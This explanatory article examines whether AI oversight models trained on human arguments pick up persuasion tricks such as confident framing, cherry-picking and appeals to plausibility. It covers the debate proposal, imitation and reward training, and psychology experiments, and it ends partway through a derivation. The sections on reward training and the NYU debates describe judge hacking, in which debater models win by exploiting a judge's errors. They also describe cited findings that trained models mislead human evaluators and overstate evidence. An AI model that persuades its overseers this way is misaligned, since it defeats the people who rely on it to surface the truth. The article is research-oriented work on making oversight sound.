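# Do oversight models trained on human arguments inherit human persuasion tricks?

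## What are oversight models, and what do they learn from human arguments?

An oversight model is an AI model that helps people supervise other AI systems by arguing, criticising or judging. Developers build these models because people often cannot tell whether an AI system's answer is right, and may find it easier to follow an argument about the answer than to check it on their own. The models learn partly from arguments written by people, including online discussions, debate speeches, comments on faulty work and the verdicts of human judges.

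People argue to win as well as to inform. A model that learns from their arguments may pick up persuasion tricks, which make a claim more convincing without making it more likely to be true. A supervisor who trusts that model would then approve more wrong answers. For this to happen, human arguments must contain such tricks, training must pass them on or strengthen them, and the tricks must mislead whoever gives the verdict. No known study tests all three conditions together. Published training recipes document how models are trained on human arguments, but they do not show that the models learn the tricks.

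### Why supervisors need help

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of giving useful feedback on work that one could neither do nor check oneself. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give the examples of a graduate-level physics problem, which takes expertise to verify, and a literature review, which takes time. Oversight also gets harder as the volume of work grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief aimed to double output with AI. The load on each code reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

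Oversight models are already in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and, by October 2025, was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Programmers edited their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, so what such a model writes influences people.

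Weak supervision also harms training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human approval. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. In their study of human debates at New York University, they recreated the problem on a small scale by hiding a story from the judge.

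In an example from later work by Arnesen and colleagues, a judge must decide why the family in a science fiction story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they hope to make money. The judge, who may be a person or a model, has not read the story. In debate, two debaters who have read it argue for opposite answers, and both may use short quotations that the judge knows to be genuine. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. In consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. A critic points out faults in a finished answer, for instance that a passage offered as proof of a mission never mentions one. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. With two answers, guessing gives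 50% on average.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes everyday use of an AI system as structured like consultancy, in which one model offers an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

### The debate proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge. It starts with tasks where a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for a model to copy. For harder tasks, a person can only recognise a good result. For still harder ones, a person would miss flaws in the result, so another system has to point them out. That criticism may also have flaws, and repeatedly having systems criticise each other's criticisms leads to debate.

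Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. This exchange is one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both agents always choose their best reply, the judge only has to settle the point where they end up.

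The method depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and self-play training, in which a model competes against copies of itself, might find that strategy. The paper presents the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

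They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A fast algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no takes the place of the human judge. On its own, $H$ can settle questions $q$ in the class P. If a model supplies supporting evidence $x$ and $H$ only checks it, $H$ can settle problems in NP, which have the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. If an opponent can then answer with any objection $y$, the form becomes $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, $H$ can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. So a weak judge could, in principle, supervise much stronger agents. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed one obstacle, the assumption that an honest debater can simulate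 an AI system for exponentially many steps.

These results assume a judge who evaluates the decisive statement correctly, but a human judge may respond to tone or to a pleasing story instead. The 2018 paper raises the concern that people believe what they want to hear, and suggests taking a majority vote of several judges or teaching people to judge better. In its example, Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. Alice shows that the weaker point is misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe the emotional one, so judges might need explicit instructions on how to treat an exposed point. The paper also concedes that training for "maximum convincing" sounds similar to training for deception, and relies on the opponent to point out the flaws. Julian Michael gave a similar answer in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* when a listener asked whether rewarding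 good debaters also rewards manipulation. He said the other debater has to point out the manipulation and the judge has to enforce rules of good faith.

The central claim doesn't fully cover persuasion, though, because a debater can mislead without saying anything false, by quoting accurately but selectively or by sounding sure. The opponent then has no lie to refute, and has to supply what is missing and get the judge to give it due weight.

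In the 2018 proposal, both agents choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Michael and colleagues, and later Arnesen and colleagues, assigned the sides instead, so they could test whether the judge found the truth. That made sense for an experiment, but it means that in training data drawn from such debates, about half the speeches come from debaters trying their best to defend a wrong answer.

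### How training uses human text

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, then applies the same kind of learning to chosen examples of the task. For a prompt $x$, such as a question and a story, and an example text $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the example:

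$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, which training changes to reduce the loss. Suppose a human debater wrote "clearly" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.1. The word adds 2.3 to the loss, but only 0.7 once the model gives it a probability of 0.5. No term in the sum depends on whether the sentence is true or whether the evidence supports it. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when good and bad patterns of argument appear as often in the model's output as in the human writing. If debaters overstate their case in three speeches out of ten, a model that imitates them perfectly does too, and it quotes evidence as often as they do.

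Reward training uses the model's own outputs. Arnesen and colleagues had their model write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, scored each by a judge model's resulting confidence in that side, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a weaker judge model vote eight times on a solution to a mathematics problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. This kind of reward favours whatever wins, and a model may win through judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

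How far reward can shift a habit depends on the starting point. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With a reward $r$, the ideal end point is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model makes a move in 5% of its speeches and the move adds 0.2 to the judge's confidence, all else being equal, ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises its share to about 28%. With a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, even a move with the same effect that starts in one speech in a million ends up in nearly all of them. Real training falls short of this because a model has to produce a rare move at least once before any judge can reward it.

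### Where human argument enters

Web text is the most widely shared source of human arguments, because every oversight model that starts from a pretrained language model has learned from it. Web text contains quarrels and advertising along with careful reasoning, and nobody has labelled which passages are fair arguments.

Debate transcripts are a narrower source, used to train models that act as debaters and consultants. Arnesen and colleagues used 564 speeches from the New York University debates, where many participants were competitive student debaters. They added 2,010 speeches by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from a set-up that picked the best of 32 drafts. Only about 22% of the debate speeches therefore came directly from people.

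Some critic models learn from critiques written by people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and ratings, mostly about summaries of short texts, and trained models to imitate them. They computed the loss only on the human-written tokens, not on the passage or the answer being criticized. The writers had no side to defend, so their critiques should contain less persuasion than debate speeches do, though this is a guess about their motives, not a measurement. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors plant bugs in code, describe each bug as if they had caught it in review, and then rank that description against three model-written critiques.

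Those rankings belong to the last route, human verdicts. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings and then trained their critic to score well on it. Longer critiques tended to get higher ratings for comprehensiveness, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge model on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies, and they estimate that roughly 10% of those verdicts may be wrong. If a person gave a wrong verdict because a speech sounded confident, the example teaches the judge model to trust confident speeches. A model trained on verdicts can therefore learn to fall for the tricks that a model trained on speeches can learn to use. Michael and colleagues suggest that developers could train a judge on the correct answers instead, which would avoid copying people's mistakes but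 requires questions with known answers.

### What counts as a persuasion trick

A persuasion trick is a feature of an argument that makes a judge more likely to accept a claim whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a judge hears a consultant's arguments and accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy is 70%. If the consultant adopts a more confident tone and these rates rise to 85% and 45%, accuracy is still 70%, but the judge accepts 50% more false claims. If only consultants arguing for false claims adopt the tone, accuracy falls to 62.5%. Good evidence might instead raise acceptance of true claims to 85% and lower acceptance of false ones to 25%, which would increase accuracy to 80%.

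Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding a low-effort strategy should not improve judge accuracy if the strategy is equally persuasive whether or not the claim is true. Accuracy can hide how often judges accept false claims, so that rate deserves separate attention. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators accepted false claims more often after models were trained on human approval.

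Confident framing means stating a claim with more certainty than the evidence supports. Stating a well-supported claim clearly and confidently is not a trick, because the judge can learn something about the evidence from the confidence. In the debate about the travelling family, two copies of one trained model argued for different answers. One wrote that the journey "is explicitly stated as a missionary endeavor", and the other wrote that the motive "is explicitly stated as financial gain". The first quoted a character's plan to have many children in a new community, and the second quoted a grandfather's boast about a past fortune. Neither passage states why the family is travelling. Both copies used the phrase "is explicitly stated", so it could not help the judge choose between their answers.

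Cherry-picking, presenting only the evidence that favours one's side, is harder to spot because every quotation may be genuine. An appeal to plausibility supports a claim with a story that fits instead of with evidence, as when a debater argues that people who set out for empty planets must be settlers. Many features of arguments can both inform and mislead. If quotations raise acceptance of true claims by 20 points and of false ones by 5, they sometimes mislead but inform on balance, and a developer who removed them would make the judge worse. A list of suspicious words is not enough to tell whether such a feature helps, because that depends on how its effect on true claims compares with its effect on false ones.

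### Inherited, amplified or discovered

A persuasion trick in a trained model can have three origins. It is inherited if the model learned it by imitating human text, amplified if the model already had it after imitation and reward made it more frequent, and discovered if it was absent from the examples and emerged because it was rewarded. Cleaning the argument data can remove an inherited trick and may slow an amplified one by lowering its starting rate, but a trick that the model can discover through reward may come back however thoroughly the data is cleaned. In practice, the line between amplified and discovered tricks is blurry, because a model pretrained on the web gives some small probability to nearly every rhetorical habit people have.

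We can tell little from a finished transcript about where the model's habit of saying "explicitly stated" came from. The model began as a general-purpose assistant, learned to imitate human speeches mixed with a larger number by GPT-4 Turbo, and then went through two rounds of reward training. The habit could have come from any of these steps. Finding out which would require counting the phrase in the human speeches and in the model's output after each stage, then training a second model on the same speeches with the overstatements removed.

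## Which persuasive moves do human arguments contain, and do they mislead people?

Psychologists have studied confident framing, cherry-picking and appeals to plausibility for decades, usually under other names. Their experiments show that all three can lead people to accept claims they shouldn't, although the effect depends heavily on whether listeners can check the claims. How often these moves occur in the arguments developers use for training is harder to tell, because most collections of human argument record who persuaded whom but not who was right. Since all of this evidence comes from human speakers and judges, it can show that human arguments contain tricks that work on people, but not that a model learns them.

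### Confident framing

People who know more about a question usually sound more confident, so someone who can't check an answer often does well to side with the more confident speaker. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested it with pairs of students who earned the most money when both partners chose the right answer. In an experiment with 82 students, each pair had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. The experimenters secretly gave one partner a target close in size to one of the shapes and the other a target midway between them, so only the first partner had useful evidence. That partner won the other over on 86% of trials and was won over on 8%.

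Another of their experiments, with 78 students, compared talking face to face with typing in a chat program. The results were nearly the same, which matters for oversight models because they mostly communicate in text. The typed conversations were very short, and partners rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, the partner with strong evidence typically proposed an answer first. But students who were quick to propose an answer tended to prevail even when their evidence was weak.

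The partners in these experiments had the same interests, and their confidence mostly reflected their evidence, so following confidence made sense. Pulford and colleagues don't expect the heuristic to work for a used-car dealer who promises a car will last five more years, since the buyer knows the dealer wants a sale. A consultant defending an assigned answer is more like the dealer than like a partner. The experiments also varied the evidence, not the confidence itself, so they don't show how much confidence adds on its own.

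*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) separated confidence from accuracy by showing college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. A Wake Forest University press release on the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students also thought this adviser knew more. Because the overconfident adviser was no more accurate,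 this is a nearly pure case of confident framing. If both advisers are right about 70% of the stocks, a client who hears "95%" instead of "70%" is given too low an estimate of the risk.

Overconfidence can make speakers less credible once they make a visible mistake. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had 48 students read a court transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. In half the versions, the witness gave the wrong time for a thief's departure. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one if there was no error, and less credible if there was, as Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident, and at first they believed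 the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants seem to have used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general.

A judge who needs help from an oversight model often has no such mistake to go on. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, compared situations with and without feedback. In one of their studies, 377 participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received an estimate from a fictional adviser and then revised their guesses. The researchers measured persuasiveness as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

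$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

Participants guessed weights from photographs, and an adviser's score measured how far they moved from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved three-quarters of the way, for a score of 0.75. When participants learned after every photograph how close the adviser had been, accurate advisers scored 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. When participants got no feedback, confident advisers scored 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60, whether or not the advice was accurate. A third group could get feedback by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery. Confident advisers again scored higher, at 0.77 against 0.54, and people checked them less: 35% ever got feedback on a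 confident adviser, compared with 53% on an unsure one.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation involves little uncertainty. Developers might get better verdicts by choosing reflective people as judges, although a forecast is much simpler to assess than a debate.

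### Cherry-picking

A judge may catch an overconfident debater in a mistake, but to detect cherry-picking, the judge has to consider evidence that nobody has presented.

Suppose that ten items of evidence bear on a claim. Each item favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. An advocate who has seen all ten shows the judge three, all favourable. The judge starts from even odds. If the judge takes the three items for a random sample, each one multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

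$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = 1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

Odds of 3.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 77%. But the advocate would have shown three favourable items whenever at least three existed. If $X$ is the number of favourable items among the ten, a judge who allows for the selection should calculate

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{P(X \ge 3 \mid \text{true})}{P(X \ge 3 \mid \text{false})} = \frac{0.99}{0.83} \approx 1.2$$

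which corresponds to 54%. An advocate can find three favourable items 83% of the time even when the claim is false, so the judge learns very little from seeing them.

The right level of confidence in the claim depends on how many items the advocate had to choose from and how many favourable ones the advocate can produce. If only three items existed and all were favourable, 77% would be correct. If a hundred existed, three favourable ones would be almost no evidence. Six favourable items out of ten would justify 79% even after allowing for the selection, because a false claim has at least six only 17% of the time.

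Over many claims, half of them true, a judge who accepts every claim for which an advocate presents three favourable items accepts 99% of the true claims and 83% of the false ones, and so is right 58% of the time. The judge would be right 65% of the time by going with the majority of three items drawn at random, and 73% of the time after seeing all ten.

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people allow for the selection when they see only one side's arguments, and made this as easy as possible. The study gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases. Some students read arguments from both sides and voted as jurors. Others read the background of a case and only one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both sides. The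 arguments were predictable and contained no facts beyond those in the background, so a student could have worked out roughly what the other side would say.

The students still leaned towards the side they had read. Those who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who saw only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who saw both predicted 11.3. The one-sided groups also gave narrower ranges around their guesses, a sign of greater confidence, although they were no more accurate and often less so. The researchers suggest that people feel sure when their information is consistent, and one side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones. In a version with 203 students and videotaped actors playing the lawyers, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly 5 votes out of 20.

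A single question greatly reduced the bias. In a later experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half of them whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, and then had them predict the vote. The question reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, so those who weren't asked had probably failed to think about the missing side rather than underrated it.

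These students had all the facts and lacked only one side's arguments, while the judge in a debate about a hidden story doesn't know what facts are missing. Asking such a judge to imagine the other side may therefore help less. The students were also predicting votes, so the experiments measure how far one-sided argument shifts people's expectations, not whether it leads them to a false belief.

Selected evidence has to be reasonably strong to persuade. Brown University (2011) describes research by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which people who received weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people who received none. One of their examples mentions a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car, which is a weak reason to expect more such cars. People seem to judge the prediction by the reason they were given and forget the other reasons it might come true.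 This is much the same mistake that Brenner's students made when they neglected whatever nobody had mentioned.

### Appeals to plausibility

A story becomes easier to believe when its parts fit together, but each added part is another thing that could be false. For any two statements $A$ and $B$, the probability that both are true can't exceed the probability that $A$ is true:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

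Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination and social justice at university, and then chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

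Critics reply that some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. People also make the error much less often when researchers ask how many out of 100 such women fit each description. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among professional forecasters who each saw only one statement, and so couldn't have misread the contrast between the two. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event was less likely. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Debaters can have the same effect when they add a motive to explain a character's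 actions.

Irrelevant science can also make an explanation more appealing. In a 2008 study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding and bad ones only restated it. Some versions also contained a remark about the brain that explained nothing. Among 81 people without training in neuroscience, the remark raised the average rating of bad explanations from about −0.7 to about 0.2 and barely changed the rating of good ones. Among neuroscience experts, it did not raise the rating of bad explanations, and it lowered the rating of good ones.

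*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 430 participants. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings of explanations, mainly among people with less expertise. But it didn't help bad explanations significantly more than good ones, so that part of the original result may not be reliable. Adding irrelevant neuroscience is still a persuasion trick even if it raises ratings of both equally.

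The effect also varies widely with the material. Over 14 years of lectures, the same researchers tried one of the explanations on 887 biology and biochemistry students, who rated the good version without the neuroscience highest. Väth and colleagues also cite a review of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but clear effect on laypeople. People's weak ability to tell good explanations from bad ones may matter more for oversight. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a seven-point scale, even though the bad ones explained nothing.

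Features other than neuroscience can also make an explanation satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label. The contractors may have shown a similar preference when they rated longer critiques of code as more comprehensive, although a longer critique can also describe more real bugs.

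### How well people resist bad arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about human judgment. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and assess each other's arguments. On this view, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own opinions, but fairly demanding when they assess someone else's. As evidence, they cite a logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone but most groups solve after discussion. Someone in the group finds the right answer, and the others recognise that the argument for it is correct.

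Mercier and other colleagues later tested the contrast directly in a 2016 study. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. The experimenters then showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of the participants who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

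These results are compatible with the experiments on persuasion tricks, given what listeners could check in each case. An argument about a logic puzzle contains everything needed to evaluate it, but the clients of an overconfident adviser couldn't see how stocks would perform, and Brenner's students couldn't see the missing arguments. People may well be good at spotting a step that doesn't follow but poor at noticing omissions or discounting a confident tone. If so, human judges should do best where debate can turn a dispute into something they can check, which the debate proposal also relies on.

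Mercier and Sperber's theory gives some reason to worry about training data, because it predicts that people routinely write one-sided arguments and leave others to find the faults. A model that imitates only the arguments would learn from people's biased reasoning and miss their more careful assessments. Also training on critiques and replies might help, unless the people who wrote them were trying to win too.

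### What collections of human argument record

Researchers often study persuasion using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) compared pairs of replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Successful replies tended to be longer and to use words that the original post had not. They also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", which is the opposite of what the confidence heuristic would suggest. Perhaps people who have just stated an opinion in public dislike being flatly contradicted. Hedging can also be a trick if the writer does it to sound agreeable and not because the evidence is uncertain.

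A delta shows that somebody changed their mind, but they may have moved from a true belief to a false one. Many of the posts concern moral or political questions, where it is hard to say what a correct answer would be. Formal debates before an audience have the same problem. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Lu Wang and colleagues studied 118 Oxford-style debates. Their model predicted which side the audience would favour with 66% accuracy from style alone, and with 74% accuracy when it also used the content of the arguments. They concluded that winning sides used stronger arguments, but the model inferred an argument's strength partly from which side won, so a misleading argument that audiences like would also count as strong.

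Competitive debate offers far more text. Allen Roush and colleagues released OpenDebateEvidence in 2024, with more than 3.5 million documents from American debating. Debaters organise their evidence into cards, each with a short claim, a citation, and a passage from the source in which the debater has marked the words to read aloud. Reading only the marked words needn't be misleading, since speakers have only a few minutes and the same debaters often prepare cards for both sides. Because the dataset keeps the unmarked text too, researchers could check how often the omissions change a passage's meaning, but they couldn't tell from the dataset which of two competing claims is true.

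Competitive debaters often come to believe the side they are randomly assigned. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported this in 2022 from international debating competitions. After debaters learned their side, their beliefs about relevant facts moved towards it, and they became more confident in its position. Because sides were assigned at random, the shift can't be explained by debaters choosing sides they already agreed with. It was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but neither an hour of hearing arguments from both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed it.

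This weakens the link between knowledge and confidence that makes the confidence heuristic useful. A debater may sound sure only because a coin toss assigned them that side, and even a careful listener won't detect insincerity, because the debater is sincere. Developers therefore couldn't fix their training data by asking debaters to write only what they believe.

Other researchers have labelled bad arguments directly. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Zhijing Jin and colleagues, 2022) collects about 2,400 examples of 13 kinds of fallacy, largely from teaching material. The collection can help train a classifier, but it can't show how common fallacies are in ordinary argument, because the researchers went looking for them. Pierpaolo Goffredo and colleagues labelled six kinds, including personal attacks, slogans and appeals to emotion, in transcripts of American presidential debates from 1960 to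 2016. These transcripts are better for estimating frequency, although candidates on television probably argue differently from people reviewing code.

Fallacy labels also fit two of the three moves poorly. An annotator can't recognise cherry-picking without knowing what evidence the speaker left out, or confident framing without knowing how strong the evidence was, and a transcript shows neither. A fallacious argument can also have a true conclusion, so a count of fallacies doesn't measure how many claims are false. No known collection gives a reliable frequency for confident framing, cherry-picking or appeals to plausibility in human argument, so the case that training data contains them rests on experiments, on how debaters prepare evidence and on a few smaller collections with known answers.

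### The New York University debates

The debates that Michael and colleagues collected are the most useful of these, because each question has an answer marked as correct. They recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

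The questions came from a reading comprehension dataset called QuALITY and concerned science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters, which the judge never saw. The researchers chose questions that most readers had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, and that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. A consultant had twice as much space. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

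$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The scores counted towards a leaderboard and not towards pay, and judges learned the correct answer after every session.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two set-ups were equally good. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Consultancies also took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for debates. Judges' average score in consultancy was −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and ending the session there.

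Dishonest consultants, who defended the wrong answer, deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of honest consultants' claims. Consultants gave judges more genuine evidence than debaters did, revealing 402 characters of new quotations per round compared with 362 for two debaters together. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because nobody trusted their unsupported claims, while a debater's claim gains weight if the opponent can't refute it. But a consultant can choose quotations from a whole story, and the calculation with ten items shows that a few favourable passages from a large supply prove little.

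The researchers also read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong. One session could have several causes. These were the main ones, as shares of the wrong verdicts in each set-up:

| What went wrong | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
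| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

Missing evidence was the largest problem in consultancy, as expected if cherry-picking is what misleads people most. Playing to a false intuition, which is close to an appeal to plausibility, caused problems with or without an opponent. Rhetoric and style, the category nearest to confident framing, mattered least. However, the percentages imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each set-up, so 8% means two sessions. Tone may also have influenced judges in ways that neither they nor the researchers noticed. These judges also got feedback after every session, so they had a chance to learn how far to trust a debater's confidence, unlike the participants without feedback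 in the weight-guessing study.

Judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although their instructions didn't tell them to punish lying. Students similarly lost faith in the confident witness who made an error. A dishonest debater could therefore win by persuading the judge that the honest one had lied. Judges were also overconfident when they were nearly certain. When they put at least 95% on an answer after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

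The comparison between debate and consultancy has some weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. Judges started with no strong opinion about the stories, so the results are weak evidence about political or other questions on which people have already made up their minds. A more skilled dishonest debater might also have found strategies that these students missed.

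The gap in the error analysis matters more for the question of inheritance. Michael and colleagues looked for causes only in sessions with wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often the same moves appeared in sessions that the judge got right. Because the correct answers are recorded for both kinds of session, researchers could count how often speeches for right and wrong answers overstate the evidence, leave out a decisive passage or rely on a story that is merely consistent with the evidence.

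## Does imitating human arguments pass these moves on to a model?

Imitation passes on habits of argument. Models trained on persuasive writing argue for one side more often, even when nobody asks them to, and models trained on peer reviews become about as severe as human reviewers. But no known experiment has tested whether a model that imitates human arguments picks up their confident framing, cherry-picking or appeals to plausibility. Much of the overconfidence in AI assistants also seems to come from training after the imitation stage, so overconfidence in an oversight model wouldn't necessarily come from the human arguments.

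### Copying the advocate along with the argument

What a debater writes depends on facts that the speech may not reveal, such as which side the debater had to defend and how much of the story the debater had read. If $z$ stands for these facts, the human speeches that answer a prompt $x$ follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

A model reaches the lowest imitation loss by reproducing the whole mixture of arguments in its training data. If half the debaters defended a wrong answer, the model will defend wrong answers half the time, using the same kinds of quotation and phrasing.

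In practice, developers name the assigned side in the prompt, which teaches the model to defend whichever side it gets. Debaters need this skill, but it affects how much a judge can learn from the way a speech is written. Suppose people overstate their evidence in 20% of speeches for right answers and in 50% of speeches for wrong ones, where they have less evidence to quote. With equal numbers of each, 71% of the speeches with overstated evidence defend the wrong answer, so an attentive judge could treat overstatement as a warning. A model that can't work out the right answer can't reproduce this difference. It overstates the evidence in 35% of its speeches for either side, so the judge can no longer use overstatement as a warning. A more capable model could copy the human pattern exactly, including the 50% rate for wrong answers.

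### Copying certainty without the knowledge behind it

Human writers often know things that the model doesn't, and their confidence may rest on that knowledge. Suppose reviewers write "clearly" in 60% of their comments, when they have checked a fact, and "perhaps" in the other 40%. A model with no means of checking can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to give "clearly" the same probability $q$ in both. Its average loss on that word is

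$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

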